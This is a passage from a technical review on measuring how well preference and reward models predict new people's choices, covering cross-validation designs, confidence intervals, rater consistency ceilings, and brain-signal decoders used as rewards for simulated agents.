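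The calibration choices used to adapt the model to a person must not count towards its accuracy. To measure the gain from personalisation, researchers must also test the pooled model on the same remaining choices, since a person's later comparisons may be harder than the early ones. They can repeat the test with 5, 10 and 20 calibration choices to see how quickly the model adapts. The median rater in PRISM made 19 comparisons, so using ten for calibration leaves nine for testing, and each correct prediction adds 11 percentage points to that person's measured accuracy. Community Alignment leaves more comparisons per person for testing.

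#### When many raters see the same prompt

When a person is held out, the text they read can still be in the training data because other people rated it too. Some Community Alignment prompts have ten or more raters, so holding out one of them leaves at least nine other people's choices between the same responses. The model can memorise which response was popular and predict it for the test person. Its accuracy then measures how much that person agrees with the majority on text the model has already seen, and may overestimate accuracy on new text.

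To test a model on new people and new prompts together, researchers can split both at once. Suppose they divide the people into five groups and the prompts into five groups, making a grid of 25 cells. They test on one cell and train only on the 16 cells that share neither its people nor its prompts. If the data are spread evenly, they train each model on 64 per cent of the comparisons, test it on 4 per cent and leave 32 per cent unused. With ten groups of each, those shares become 81, 1 and 18 per cent.

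The unused cells can serve as further tests. Cells with new people and known prompts show how much worse the model predicts when only the people change, and those with known people and new prompts isolate the effect of new text. In PRISM, almost every prompt has a single rater, so holding out a person also removes that person's prompts. A fair comparison with known people must therefore also use conversations that were left out of training.

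### Cheaper versions for thousands of people

LOSO on Community Alignment would mean training 3,603 models. At one hour each, that would take 150 days on a single machine, not counting any tuning inside the folds.

Grouped k-fold validation divides the people at random into k groups and holds out one group at a time. With k = 10, it takes ten training runs, and every person still gets an accuracy from a model trained without their choices. Researchers can compute the same mean, spread and worst tenth as before. The main drawback is that each model trains on only 90 per cent of the people. If more raters would improve the model, the measured accuracy will be slightly lower than that of a final model trained on everyone.

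Statisticians disagree about whether small folds also make the error estimate less reliable. Varoquaux advises against leaving out one case at a time, because a tiny test set gives a poor measure of error, and recommends test sets of 10 to 20 per cent of the data. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, dispute the common belief that leaving out one observation makes the overall estimate more variable. They show that, to a first approximation, the variance does not depend on the number of folds, and that leave-one-out generally has the smallest variance as long as more training data does not make a model's estimated error less stable. In their simulations with 250 observations, the variance of two common error measures fell steadily from two folds to five, to ten and to leave-one-out.

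Their theory requires independent observations, so it could cover LOSO if each person counts as one observation. It would not apply if each comparison counted as one, because several comparisons come from the same person. On this account, the main reason to use ten folds instead of 3,603 is to save computation.

A seen/unseen split takes even less compute because it requires training only one model. Researchers hold out all the data from some people and a few conversations from everyone else, then train the model on the rest. The difference in the model's accuracy between the two held-out sets is the unseen-person gap.

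The drawback is that the two accuracies are measured on different people. Suppose a researcher holds out 360 raters, a tenth of Community Alignment, and individual accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points. Their average accuracy then has a standard error of 15 / √360, or about 0.8 points. A one-point gap could easily arise because the held-out raters happened to be harder to predict.

Grouped k-fold can avoid this problem if researchers reserve a few test conversations from every person and never train on them. With ten folds, each person's other conversations are used to train nine of the ten models. Researchers can then compare the tenth model's accuracy on that person's reserved conversations with the accuracy of the other nine. This gives a gap for each person, so differences in how predictable people are cancel out.

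### A Bayesian approximation

With smaller statistical models of choice, researchers can approximate LOSO without retraining. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, each person has their own parameters, such as how much they like long answers, and these parameters follow a distribution across the population. Fitting the model produces thousands of plausible sets of parameter values, called posterior draws. The usual score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a held-out person's choices, summed over people. Unlike accuracy, this score reflects how confident each prediction was.

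Importance sampling fits the model once, to everyone, and then reweights the draws to imitate a fit without person j. Each draw gets a weight proportional to

1 / p(y_j | draw),

where p is the probability of all of person j's choices under that draw. If one draw gives those choices a probability of 0.2 and another gives them 0.02, the first gets a tenth of the weight of the second. Person j's data had made the first draw look more plausible, and the weights undo this.

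Standard importance sampling often fails when a whole person is left out, as Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026) found in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*. The draws include person j's own parameters, which were fitted to j's choices. A model fitted without j's data would have to predict those choices from the population's distribution of tastes. That distribution can differ so much from the one fitted to j's choices that the weights become too uneven to trust.

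The remedy is to average p over the population distribution of tastes, so that common tastes count more than rare ones. Riha and colleagues compared 11 strategies and found that this step made importance sampling much more reliable. The Laplace approximation, which replaces the exact average with one based on a bell curve, often needed the least computation but could be biased. Bridge sampling was more accurate but took longer. A diagnostic called Pareto k̂ shows when the importance weights are too uneven. With more than about 2,200 draws, a value of 0.7 or above means the estimate is unreliable.

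Even when the model is refitted without each person, a simple averaging method can make the scores unreliable. The method draws random tastes from the population and averages the probability of the person's choices under them. If the person's tastes are unusual, few of the draws may come close to them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used importance sampling on human choices between simulated slot machines, with 45 people in a two-machine task and 31 in a four-machine task. In the two-machine task, their best model scored −0.329 per choice, which means it typically gave the option the person picked a probability of 0.72. Their simplest model scored −0.393, or about 0.68. They don't describe averaging over the left-out person's own parameters, so small differences between their models may partly come from the importance-sampling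 approximation.

Researchers can also use importance sampling to leave out one choice at a time, which would otherwise require refitting the model for every observation. *Adaptive sequential Monte Carlo for structured cross validation in Bayesian hierarchical models* (2025) describes this version, which estimates how well the model predicts new choices by people already in the data. Neither version can be applied directly to ordinary reward models, because training a neural network usually produces a single set of parameters, with no posterior draws to reweight.

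### Confidence intervals

A mean accuracy from LOSO needs a confidence interval. One mistake is to treat every comparison as independent, which can make the interval badly wrong. In the worked example, 380 independent comparisons with 75 per cent accuracy would have a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95 per cent interval of about 71 to 79 per cent. But more than half of the comparisons come from rater A and contain little information about anyone else. Treating people as the units gives the 66 per cent mean a standard error of 15.6 / √10, or 4.9 points, and a 95 per cent interval of about 55 to 77 per cent.

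This interval still doesn't account for the training data that the folds share. With ten raters, any two of the ten models have eight training raters in common. An unusual rater affects the nine models that train on their choices, and may raise or lower accuracy for all nine people those models are tested on. The ten accuracies are therefore not independent, although the standard error assumes they are.

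Bengio and Grandvalet analysed the problem in 2004. As *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) explains, they broke the variance of a cross-validated mean into the variance of a single error, the covariance between errors in the same fold and the covariance between errors in different folds. LOSO has only one person per fold, so if each person counts as one unit, the formula simplifies to

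variance of the mean = σ²/m + ((m − 1)/m) γ,

where σ² is the variance of one person's measured accuracy and γ is the covariance between two people's accuracies. The naive estimate divides the observed variance by m, and on average it is too small by exactly γ. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no method can estimate the full variance without bias from a single run for every kind of data. *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016), which deals with leaving out whole sources of data, comes to the same conclusion about random and k-fold splits.

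The intervals can be much too narrow. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features, only four of which affected the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the true prediction error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10 per cent of the time. If the same factor applied to the ten raters, which it may not, their interval would run from 48 to 84 per cent.

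Adding more people does not necessarily solve the problem. Each person has less influence on the model in a larger dataset, but O'Connell and Speiser show that the part of the variance missing from the naive estimate can shrink at the same rate as the part it includes. In one of their simulations, the missing part made up 45 per cent of the total to a first approximation, so a correct interval would have been about 1.35 times as wide. Naive intervals are commonly too narrow, but they also show that the missing part can be negative, which makes the intervals too wide.

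Repeating grouped k-fold with new random groups does not show how much the result would change with a different sample of people, because every repetition uses the same people. The spread of the repeated results measures only the effect of the grouping. LOSO has no random grouping, so repeating it would give the same answer apart from any randomness in training.

Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which sets aside one fold, runs cross-validation on the rest and compares the resulting estimate with the error on that fold. In many of their examples, the method gave intervals with approximately the right coverage, but it takes many more training runs. (Researchers also use the name for a different procedure, in which an inner round of cross-validation chooses settings.) O'Connell and Speiser suggest simulating new datasets from an estimate of the population and rerunning the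 whole procedure on each, but the results depend on how accurate that estimate is. For preference data, both methods would need to keep each person's comparisons together.

These intervals also don't quite measure the accuracy of the model that developers release. Bates and colleagues prove for ordinary linear regression that cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on many samples from the same population, not the error of the one model fitted to the data at hand. LOSO is thus better suited to comparing training methods than to measuring the accuracy of one finished model.

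To compare a pooled model with a personalised one, researchers should calculate the difference in accuracy for each person and then the standard error of those differences. If both models predict A well and J poorly, taking the difference removes that shared variation. With ten people whose differences have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error is 1.6 points, compared with 4.9 for the pooled model's accuracy in the example. The differences still come from models trained on overlapping data, so a confidence interval based on this standard error can also be too narrow.

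## Why accuracy differs from person to person

In the ten-rater example, the pooled model was right 85 per cent of the time for rater A and 35 per cent for rater J. A spread like this can have four causes. People may have made too few test choices for a reliable estimate, some may choose too inconsistently for any model to predict them well, some may have faced harder comparisons, or their preferences may differ. A personalised model can learn more about what a person likes only if preferences differ, so a wide spread alone is not a reason to build one.

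### Too few test choices

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.63 for everyone, and each person makes 15 test comparisons. The standard error of one person's measured accuracy is √(0.63 × 0.37 / 15), or about 0.12. By chance alone, measured accuracy should range from 0.39 to 0.87 for about 95 per cent of people. It would be below one half for about 15 per cent, and would average 0.41 for the lowest tenth. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 93 comparisons per person.

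Researchers can estimate this noise and subtract it. If a person has a measured accuracy a on n comparisons, the estimated sampling variance is a(1 − a) / (n − 1). Averaging this over people gives

real variance ≈ observed variance of the accuracies − average sampling variance.

For the ten raters, the observed variance is 0.0243 and the average sampling variance is 0.0101. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves 0.0143, which lowers the estimated standard deviation from 15.6 to 12 percentage points. With few people the result can be negative, in which case there is no evidence that accuracy really differs between them.

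The formula treats a person's comparisons as independent. But turns in one conversation resemble each other, so the model tends to get them right or wrong together. The true sampling noise is therefore larger than the formula gives, and the corrected spread still overstates how much accuracy differs from person to person.

The correction also applies to the group, not to individuals. The model's 7 correct predictions out of 20 for Rater J are only weak evidence of unusual taste, because if its true accuracy for J were 50 per cent, it would still get 7 or fewer right about 13 per cent of the time.

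### Two populations with the same accuracies

The spread that remains is real, but it may have nothing to do with taste. Two imaginary populations show why.

In population 1, half the comparisons depend on quality, which everyone values, and half depend on a style that 60 per cent of people like and 40 per cent dislike. Everyone picks the option they prefer 90 per cent of the time. The pooled model learns to favour quality and the style the majority likes, so it predicts the majority's choices correctly 90 per cent of the time. For the minority, it is correct 90 per cent of the time on quality and 10 per cent on style, which averages 50 per cent.

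In population 2, everyone has the same preferences. Sixty per cent of people pick their preferred option 90 per cent of the time, and the other 40 per cent choose at random. The pooled model is again right 90 per cent of the time for the first group and 50 per cent for the second.

The pooled model's average accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 in both populations, and the standard deviation of individual accuracies is also the same, about 0.2. Fitting a separate model to each person raises the average to 0.9 in population 1 but leaves it at 0.74 in population 2. Researchers can't distinguish the two populations from the pooled model's individual accuracies, however precisely they measure them.

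The missing information is how consistently each person chooses. Let c be the probability that a person picks the option they prefer, and let m be the share of comparisons on which the model picks that option. The model is right when it and the person both pick the preferred option, or when both pick the other one:

accuracy = mc + (1 − m)(1 − c).

The minority in population 1 has m = 0.5 and c = 0.9, which gives 0.5. The random choosers in population 2 have c = 0.5, which gives 0.5 whatever m is. A perfect personalised model has m = 1 and an accuracy of c, so the most that personalisation could gain for a person is c minus the pooled model's accuracy. (The formula assumes that people are equally consistent whether or not the model has their preference right. In practice both the person and the model are likely to slip on close calls.)

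Researchers can estimate c by asking people to make the same choice again. They can also test a model fitted to one person on another person's choices. The table shows the result each test would give if every personal model had learned all there is to learn about the person it was fitted to.

| Group | Pooled model | Own model | Another person's model, on average | Same choice when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
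| Population 1, majority | 90% | 90% | 74% | 82% |
| Population 1, minority | 50% | 90% | 66% | 82% |
| Population 2, consistent | 90% | 90% | 74% | 82% |
| Population 2, random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

### Asking people to choose again

Someone who picks the preferred option 90 per cent of the time gives the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Working backwards from a repeat rate R gives

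c = (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2.

A person's noise ceiling is the best accuracy any model could reach in predicting their choices. It is higher than the rate at which they repeat their own choices, because a slip on either occasion can make the two choices differ, while a model's prediction is compared with only one choice.

The formula is exact only if the person is equally consistent on every comparison. Someone who always makes the same choice on half the comparisons and chooses at random on the rest has a repeat rate and a ceiling of 0.75, but the formula gives a ceiling of 0.85. The true ceiling lies between the repeat rate and the formula's estimate.

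In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to stored information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68 per cent). The rate was 73.9 per cent where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better. The overall rate puts the ceiling on prediction accuracy somewhere between 68 and 80 per cent, though this estimate is rough because it rests on ten people. The scale also offered "about the same", so some of the changed answers may have been moves to a tie.

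The researchers trained a reward model on only the clear preferences and tested it on people who were not in the training data. It was right 72.8 per cent of the time. That is close to the limit if the highest possible accuracy is 73.9 per cent, but for these choices it could be as high as 85 per cent.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer series of repeats. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six scenarios appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered. The paper defines stability as the share of times that a participant chose the patient they chose more often. This estimates c directly but slightly too high, because someone tossing a coin 20 times would score 59 per cent on average rather than 50.

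In the larger of the two studies, 52 participants gave enough answers for analysis. For each scenario, the table compares the popularity of the leading patient with average stability. The first is the highest accuracy a pooled model could reach, and the second is roughly what a model could reach if it knew each person's usual choice.

| Repeated scenario | Same prediction for everyone | Each person's usual choice |
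|---|---|---|
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |
| Three uncontroversial scenarios | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |

On the second controversial scenario the participants split almost evenly, yet the average participant chose the same patient 86 per cent of the time. Most of the split therefore came from people disagreeing with each other rather than changing their own answers. Personalisation could have raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on that scenario, but not on the uncontroversial ones. Boerstler and colleagues chose the controversial scenarios to divide people, so the gain would be smaller over a typical set of patients.

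Consistency also varied between people. On the controversial scenarios, individual stability ranged from 50 to 100 per cent, and only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six scenarios. Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because on the second controversial scenario participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average) than when they kept to it (9.1 seconds). Stability was higher when a model fitted to the participant's own choices gave the two patients very different scores (a correlation of 0.43). People seem to waver mainly when they find the options close, so some participants may look inconsistent partly because they faced more close decisions.

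#### Repeated ratings

Psychologists have long used repeated ratings to separate private taste from noise. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* explains that this method needs at least two sets of ratings from each person, because with only one set, an unusually high score could reflect either the rater's taste or a passing whim.

Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, had 60 students, ten for each of six traits, rate 200 faces twice. Gender ratings correlated at 0.87 between a student's first and second attempts and at 0.79 between students, compared with 0.62 and 0.37 for dominance. Raters who are inconsistent can't agree closely with anyone else. Dividing the correlation between students by the correlation between attempts gives a rough estimate of how well two perfectly consistent people would agree,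 which is 0.91 for gender and 0.60 for dominance. Inconsistency therefore explains only part of the disagreement about dominance. They also computed the beholder index, the share of stable variation in ratings that comes from private taste, and concluded that private and shared taste mattered about equally for dominance and trustworthiness.

### Harder comparisons

A model may do badly on someone because that person's comparisons are difficult. Suppose a pooled model is right for everyone 90 per cent of the time on easy pairs and 60 per cent on hard ones. It will be right 84 per cent of the time for a person whose pairs are 80 per cent easy, but only 66 per cent for a person whose pairs are 20 per cent easy, even if the two have identical tastes and are equally consistent.

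Comparing people on the same pairs avoids this problem, but PRISM has almost no shared prompts. When people saw different pairs, researchers can instead calculate the accuracy to expect for each person. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, so that options given a 70 per cent chance win 70 per cent of the time, the expected accuracy on a pair is the larger of its two probabilities. The average of these values over a person's pairs is that person's benchmark. Accuracy well below the benchmark suggests that the person's choices are inconsistent or that their tastes differ from those the model learned, but it doesn't show which.

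### Ceilings from other people's answers

Most preference datasets contain no repeated choices, so researchers often estimate a ceiling on accuracy from how much people disagree with each other. That ceiling applies only to models that make the same predictions for everyone, and a personalised model can exceed it. In population 1, the ceiling is 74 per cent for a pooled model and 90 per cent when estimated from repeated choices, so personalisation could add up to 16 points. In population 2, both ceilings are 74 per cent.

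Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, estimated a lower and an upper bound on the pooled ceiling in a study of how people recognise images. For the lower bound, they left out one person at a time and predicted that person's answers from the average of everyone else's. For the upper bound, they searched for the single set of predictions that best fitted all the participants. The lower bound is too low because an average over a limited number of people is noisy. The upper bound is too high because the predictions are fitted partly to noise in the same answers they are tested on.

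With small panels, the two bounds can be far apart. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, asked panels of five professional designers to compare AI-generated designs on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. All five agreed on 17.3 per cent of pairs, 36.1 per cent split four to one and 46.6 per cent split three to two. From these votes they calculated a ceiling of

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741.

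Zhu and colleagues describe this as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. But the formula counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority, and five people tossing coins would score 0.69 on it. (Their table gives 0.625 for random raters, which doesn't match the binomial distribution they say those votes follow.)

Leaving out the designer's own vote gives a much lower figure. When the panel splits three to two, the other four designers vote three to one against a designer in the minority, and they tie when the designer is in the majority. If a tie counts as half right, the average over all pairs is 0.60, compared with 0.50 if the designers had tossed coins. In Golan and colleagues' terms, 0.741 is an upper bound and 0.60 is a lower bound. The choice of bound changes how good a model looks. For example, Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on the designers'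 choices, and its accuracy of 0.611 is 13 percentage points below the upper bound but about level with the lower one.

A model's accuracy can also exceed the rate at which two people agree. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports on 5,651 comparisons, each labelled by three experts. Two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. But all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of comparisons. If the rest split two to one, a model that always sided with the majority would match the average expert about 86 per cent of the time. The paper's model, at 65.7 per cent, may therefore have more room to improve than the paper suggests.

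#### Looking for camps without repeated choices

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether their designers disagreed because of noise or because they belonged to groups with different tastes. They looked for cycles, in which most of the panel prefers design A to B, B to C, and C to A. If five people rank four designs at random, a cycle appears about 21 per cent of the time. The rate was between 6 and 15 per cent on the nine criteria, and significantly below 21 per cent on four of them. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking with individual noise, and that a more complex model would have no distinct groups to find.

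This test would miss the camps in population 1. If a panel of five contains two camps, each with its own consistent ranking, the majority always follows the larger camp, so its preferences can't form a cycle, which takes at least three different rankings. So a low rate of cycles doesn't rule out a minority that consistently disagrees. In one of the panels, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer on each of the five criteria. That designer may have unusual taste or may be less careful. Having the designer repeat some comparisons would help show which.

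### One person's model on another person's choices

If people differ in taste, a model fitted to one person should predict that person better than it predicts others. But the average difference can mislead, as the two populations show. In population 2, accuracy for consistent people falls from 90 per cent with their own model to 74 per cent with someone else's, exactly as it does for the majority in population 1. The consistent people in population 2 all share the same taste, and the drop occurs because 40 per cent of the other models were fitted to random choosers and have no predictive value.

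The people whom the pooled model predicts badly are more informative. In population 1, their own models predict their choices correctly 90 per cent of the time, and other people's models do so 66 per cent of the time. In population 2, both figures are 50 per cent. Researchers can also swap models only among people whose own models work well. This would remove the difference in accuracy between own and swapped models in population 2 but not in population 1.

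In a related comparison on the kidney choices, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate random forest to each session of each participant, used it to predict the choice between every possible pair of patients, and counted how often two models made the same prediction. Even if a person were perfectly consistent, two sessions would not produce identical models, because each session had only 60 scenarios. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with answers generated by a fixed rule.

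| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of answers from a fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Two sessions of the same participant | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different participants | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Taken at face value, the results imply that inconsistency lowers agreement by seven to nine points and that differences between people lower it by about another six. Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others. But to compare different people, they fitted each person's model to all of that person's sessions, which gave it up to ten times as much data as the models used to compare people with themselves. More data makes a model less erratic and so raises agreement, so the real gap between people is probably wider than six points.

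Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, measured accuracy on data from the same survey and found almost no personalisation gain. With a method called XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, models fitted to individuals were right 91.9 per cent of the time in the first dataset, compared with 91.5 per cent for one group model. In the second, the group model was ahead by 90.9 to 89.9 per cent. (Sheraz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that individual models consistently did better.)

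These results don't show that the participants agreed with each other. The group model's inputs included the participant's city, time zone and response time, and the test data came from a random split of everyone's answers. Those inputs could partly identify who was choosing, so the group model is a poor proxy for a pooled model. It also had many times more training data than any individual model, which could have offset any accuracy it lost by averaging across people.

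If a model predicts its own rater poorly, its poor predictions for other raters are weak evidence that people's tastes differ. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) fitted a separate model to each of five people's ratings of artworks, with about 140 training examples per person. The models' predictions for their own raters correlated with the actual ratings at only 0.20 to 0.40, and their predictions for other raters were about as accurate or slightly worse. Noisy ratings or too little data, both of which the paper mentions, would therefore explain the poor results across raters just as well as highly individual taste in art, which the paper takes them to confirm.

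*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) used far more data, from about 20,000 raters in ten public datasets. Its models estimated a new person's taste from a few of that person's judgments and predicted the rest. With 20 ratings from the new person, personalisation raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings of facial attractiveness from 0.590 to 0.622. The gain for artworks was about three times as large.

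The difference seems to come from how people disagree. For faces, people mostly valued the same features but gave them different weights. For artworks, they differed mainly in whether they preferred abstract or figurative work, and 28 per cent of raters leaned the opposite way from the population. These raters were at one end of a continuous range of tastes, not in a separate group. The gain also depended on who was rating. With 100 ratings per person, it was 0.123 in the main art dataset but only 0.028 among 129 students in Japan and China who rated some of the same works.

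Those students also rated fashion and landscapes, so Higashi could check whether the same people were hard to predict in every domain. To some extent they were, as the personalised model's accuracy for a student in one domain correlated with its accuracy in another at 0.29 to 0.40. But how much a student gained from personalisation in one domain did not significantly correlate with their gain in another, and no correlation was larger than 0.17.

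## Laboratory studies of behaviour and brain signals

In a laboratory, researchers decide what each person sees and can often check predictions against a known answer, which rules out some of the reasons accuracy differs between people. But the samples tend to be small, and in many experiments that hold people out, the model predicts a brain response or a movement instead of a choice.

### Blood flow in the prefrontal cortex

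In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that reads people's reactions from brain signals works on new people. With such a model, an AI agent could learn from those reactions without asking anyone to choose between options. They used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), in which a headband shines infrared light into the forehead to measure changes in blood flow in the prefrontal cortex.

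The 25 participants, aged 19 to 27, watched or steered agents in three simulated tasks. A robot arm had to put a cube on a target, a spacecraft had to land between flags, and a bird had to fly through gaps between pipes. The three tasks and two roles made six conditions. Each participant did three or four of them, for two to five minutes each, and every condition had at least ten participants.

When participants watched, the agent performed almost perfectly until a random moment and then began to fail. The robot arm, for example, moved the cube smoothly to the wrong place, or jerked about and dropped it. Software labelled the agent's performance from its actions, and a small neural network was trained to predict the label from a few seconds of the brain recording. The two-class version used the labels optimal and suboptimal, and a three-class version added a worst case, such as a crash.

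The scores are F1 values, which run from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. Random guessing scores 0.50 with two classes and 0.33 with three. "Known" means new data from people in the training set, and "unseen" means data from people left out of it. "Calibrated" means the model also trained on a fifth of the unseen person's data and was tested on the rest.

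| Condition | Known, two classes | Unseen | Calibrated | Known, three classes | Unseen | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, watching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Robot, steering | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Spacecraft, watching | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Spacecraft, steering | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Bird, watching | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
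| Bird, steering | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

For people watching the robot, the two-class score fell from 0.72 on known people to 0.54 on unseen people, and calibration raised it to 0.57. Across the six conditions, scores for unseen people ranged from 0.44 to 0.54. With three classes, no condition scored above chance for unseen people.

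Santaniello and colleagues report that calibration raised F1 by 17 per cent with two classes and 41 per cent with three. These are relative increases, and the first doesn't match their table. The two-class average rises from 0.49 to 0.553, an increase of 13 per cent, and averaging the six separate increases gives 14 per cent. The three-class figure matches to within rounding. The absolute gains are 6 and 12 points, and the calibrated two-class model is only about 5 points above chance.

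Models trained on one person's data scored 0.79 with two classes and 0.75 with three on that person's held-out data, but none worked on anyone else. Santaniello and colleagues also trained models to predict how far the agent's action was from a good one. For people in the training data, these models explained 77 per cent of the variation when participants watched and 81 per cent when they steered. For new people steering the spacecraft, they explained 1 per cent, rising to 23 per cent after calibration on 30 per cent of the person's data. No other condition improved enough to be useful.

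#### Overlapping windows

The scores for known people may be too high. Each window of the recording lasted five to seven seconds, and a new one started every one or two seconds, so neighbouring windows shared between 60 and 86 per cent of their signal. Santaniello and colleagues put 60 per cent of the data in the training set, but they don't say whether they kept all the windows from an episode in the same set.

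If Santaniello and colleagues split the windows at random, nearly every test window would overlap with a training window, usually one with the same label. With five-second windows that start two seconds apart, four other windows overlap each test window. The chance that at least one of them is in the training data is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97 per cent. They discarded some windows to balance the classes, which would lower this figure a little. A model could then do well by recognising stretches of recording from the training data, much as the record-wise models in Saeb and colleagues' work benefited from recognising people.

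Leaving out a person removes all of that person's windows from the training data, so the scores for unseen people don't have this problem. The calibrated scores might, because the same calculation gives a 59 per cent chance of overlap when a fifth of the windows are in the calibration set. The way the researchers split the data could therefore explain some of the drop from 0.72 to 0.54 and some of the gain from calibration. Splitting by whole episodes would show how much.

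The score for known people also depends heavily on other analysis choices. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier short paper on the same recordings, reported an average of 76.7 per cent for the same kind of network with two classes. Using fewer features raised one score from 72 to 86.3 per cent. Most models still transferred poorly to other participants. The poor results on new people are therefore better established than the size of the gap between known and new people.

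### Brain responses to mistakes

An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures electrical activity at the scalp, which changes much faster than blood flow. When people see something go wrong, the EEG often contains a characteristic response called an error-related potential. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used these responses to train a simulated robot arm.

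Kim and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate the probability that a person had perceived an error. They used recordings from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot that sometimes did something unexpected. In leave-one-subject-out validation, accuracy was between 70 and 90 per cent for most people but barely above chance for some.

The simulated arm had to pick up a can and carry it to a goal without hitting four obstacles. At each step it received a brain-based reward of 1 − p, plus rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. In the last third of training, it succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts on average. An arm without the brain-based reward never succeeded, and one with a detailed, hand-designed reward succeeded in 54 per cent of attempts. Results varied widely between people and training runs, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage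 points for the brain-based reward.

An inaccurate decoder can still be useful because the arm learns from thousands of steps. Suppose a decoder reports an error after 60 per cent of bad actions and 40 per cent of good ones. Any single report is unreliable, but good actions receive more reward on average, and the noise cancels out over many steps. The arm can therefore learn from a decoder that is only slightly better than chance for a new person, but if the decoder were consistently wrong, the arm would learn to repeat bad actions.

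In a follow-up with the same 12 people, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*) varied the weight of the brain-based reward. The arm succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts without this reward, 37 per cent with a weight of 0.3 and 14 per cent with a weight of 0.5. For nearly all 12 people, the arm learned faster with a weight of 0.3 than without feedback. The paper says in one place that each decoder was trained on the other eleven people, and in another that an independent decoder was trained on each person's own data. Only the first method would test the decoder on new people.

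A more serious limitation of both experiments is that the participants never saw the simulated arm. The researchers replayed recordings of people watching a different robot. They describe the recordings as aligned in time with the simulation, but they don't explain how they matched a person's response to that robot's mistake with a particular action by the simulated arm. Without such a match, the brain-based reward would carry no information about whether the arm had just done well or badly.

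Neither study reports a control experiment with shuffled recordings. If the arm learned just as fast from shuffled responses, the improvement would come from having an extra, frequent reward and not from what people perceived. The decoder accuracies are therefore better evidence about transfer to new people than the arm's success rates are.

### Different signals, same preferences

Poor results from a brain decoder on new people don't show that those people want different things. A recorded signal depends on two steps, which can be written as

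signal = h_i(r_i(x)),

where x is what person i sees, r_i(x) is how good or bad it seems to that person, and h_i is the way this judgement appears in the recording. Both steps can differ between people, but only r_i concerns preference.

Suppose two people both dislike seeing the robot drop the cube, but blood flow under one sensor rises in the first person and falls in the second. A decoder trained on the first person would make wrong predictions for the second, even though both would choose the same robot if asked. The unseen-person gap would therefore be large without any difference in taste.

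Conversely, if two people want the robot to take different routes but show the same brain response to any route they dislike, a decoder would transfer perfectly from one to the other. A pooled preference model, which predicts choices from the route rather than from brain signals, would fail on at least one of them.

In the fNIRS and EEG experiments, the labels came from the robot's behaviour under one rule for everyone, not from participants' preferences, so differences in taste can't have changed the correct answers. The experiments are therefore a fairly clean test of whether signals carry over between people. Santaniello and colleagues list noise, head movement and variation between people as limits of fNIRS, and some participants called watching the agents "boring". Kim and colleagues suggest signal quality, the strength of a person's error response and engagement with the task as possible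 factors.

Calibrating a decoder of this kind fits it to how a person's brain responds, not what they like. Researchers could separate the two by recording brain signals and stated choices from the same people. If a model trained on other people's choices predicts a new person well but a decoder trained on other people's signals doesn't, the new person differs from the others in their brain signals.

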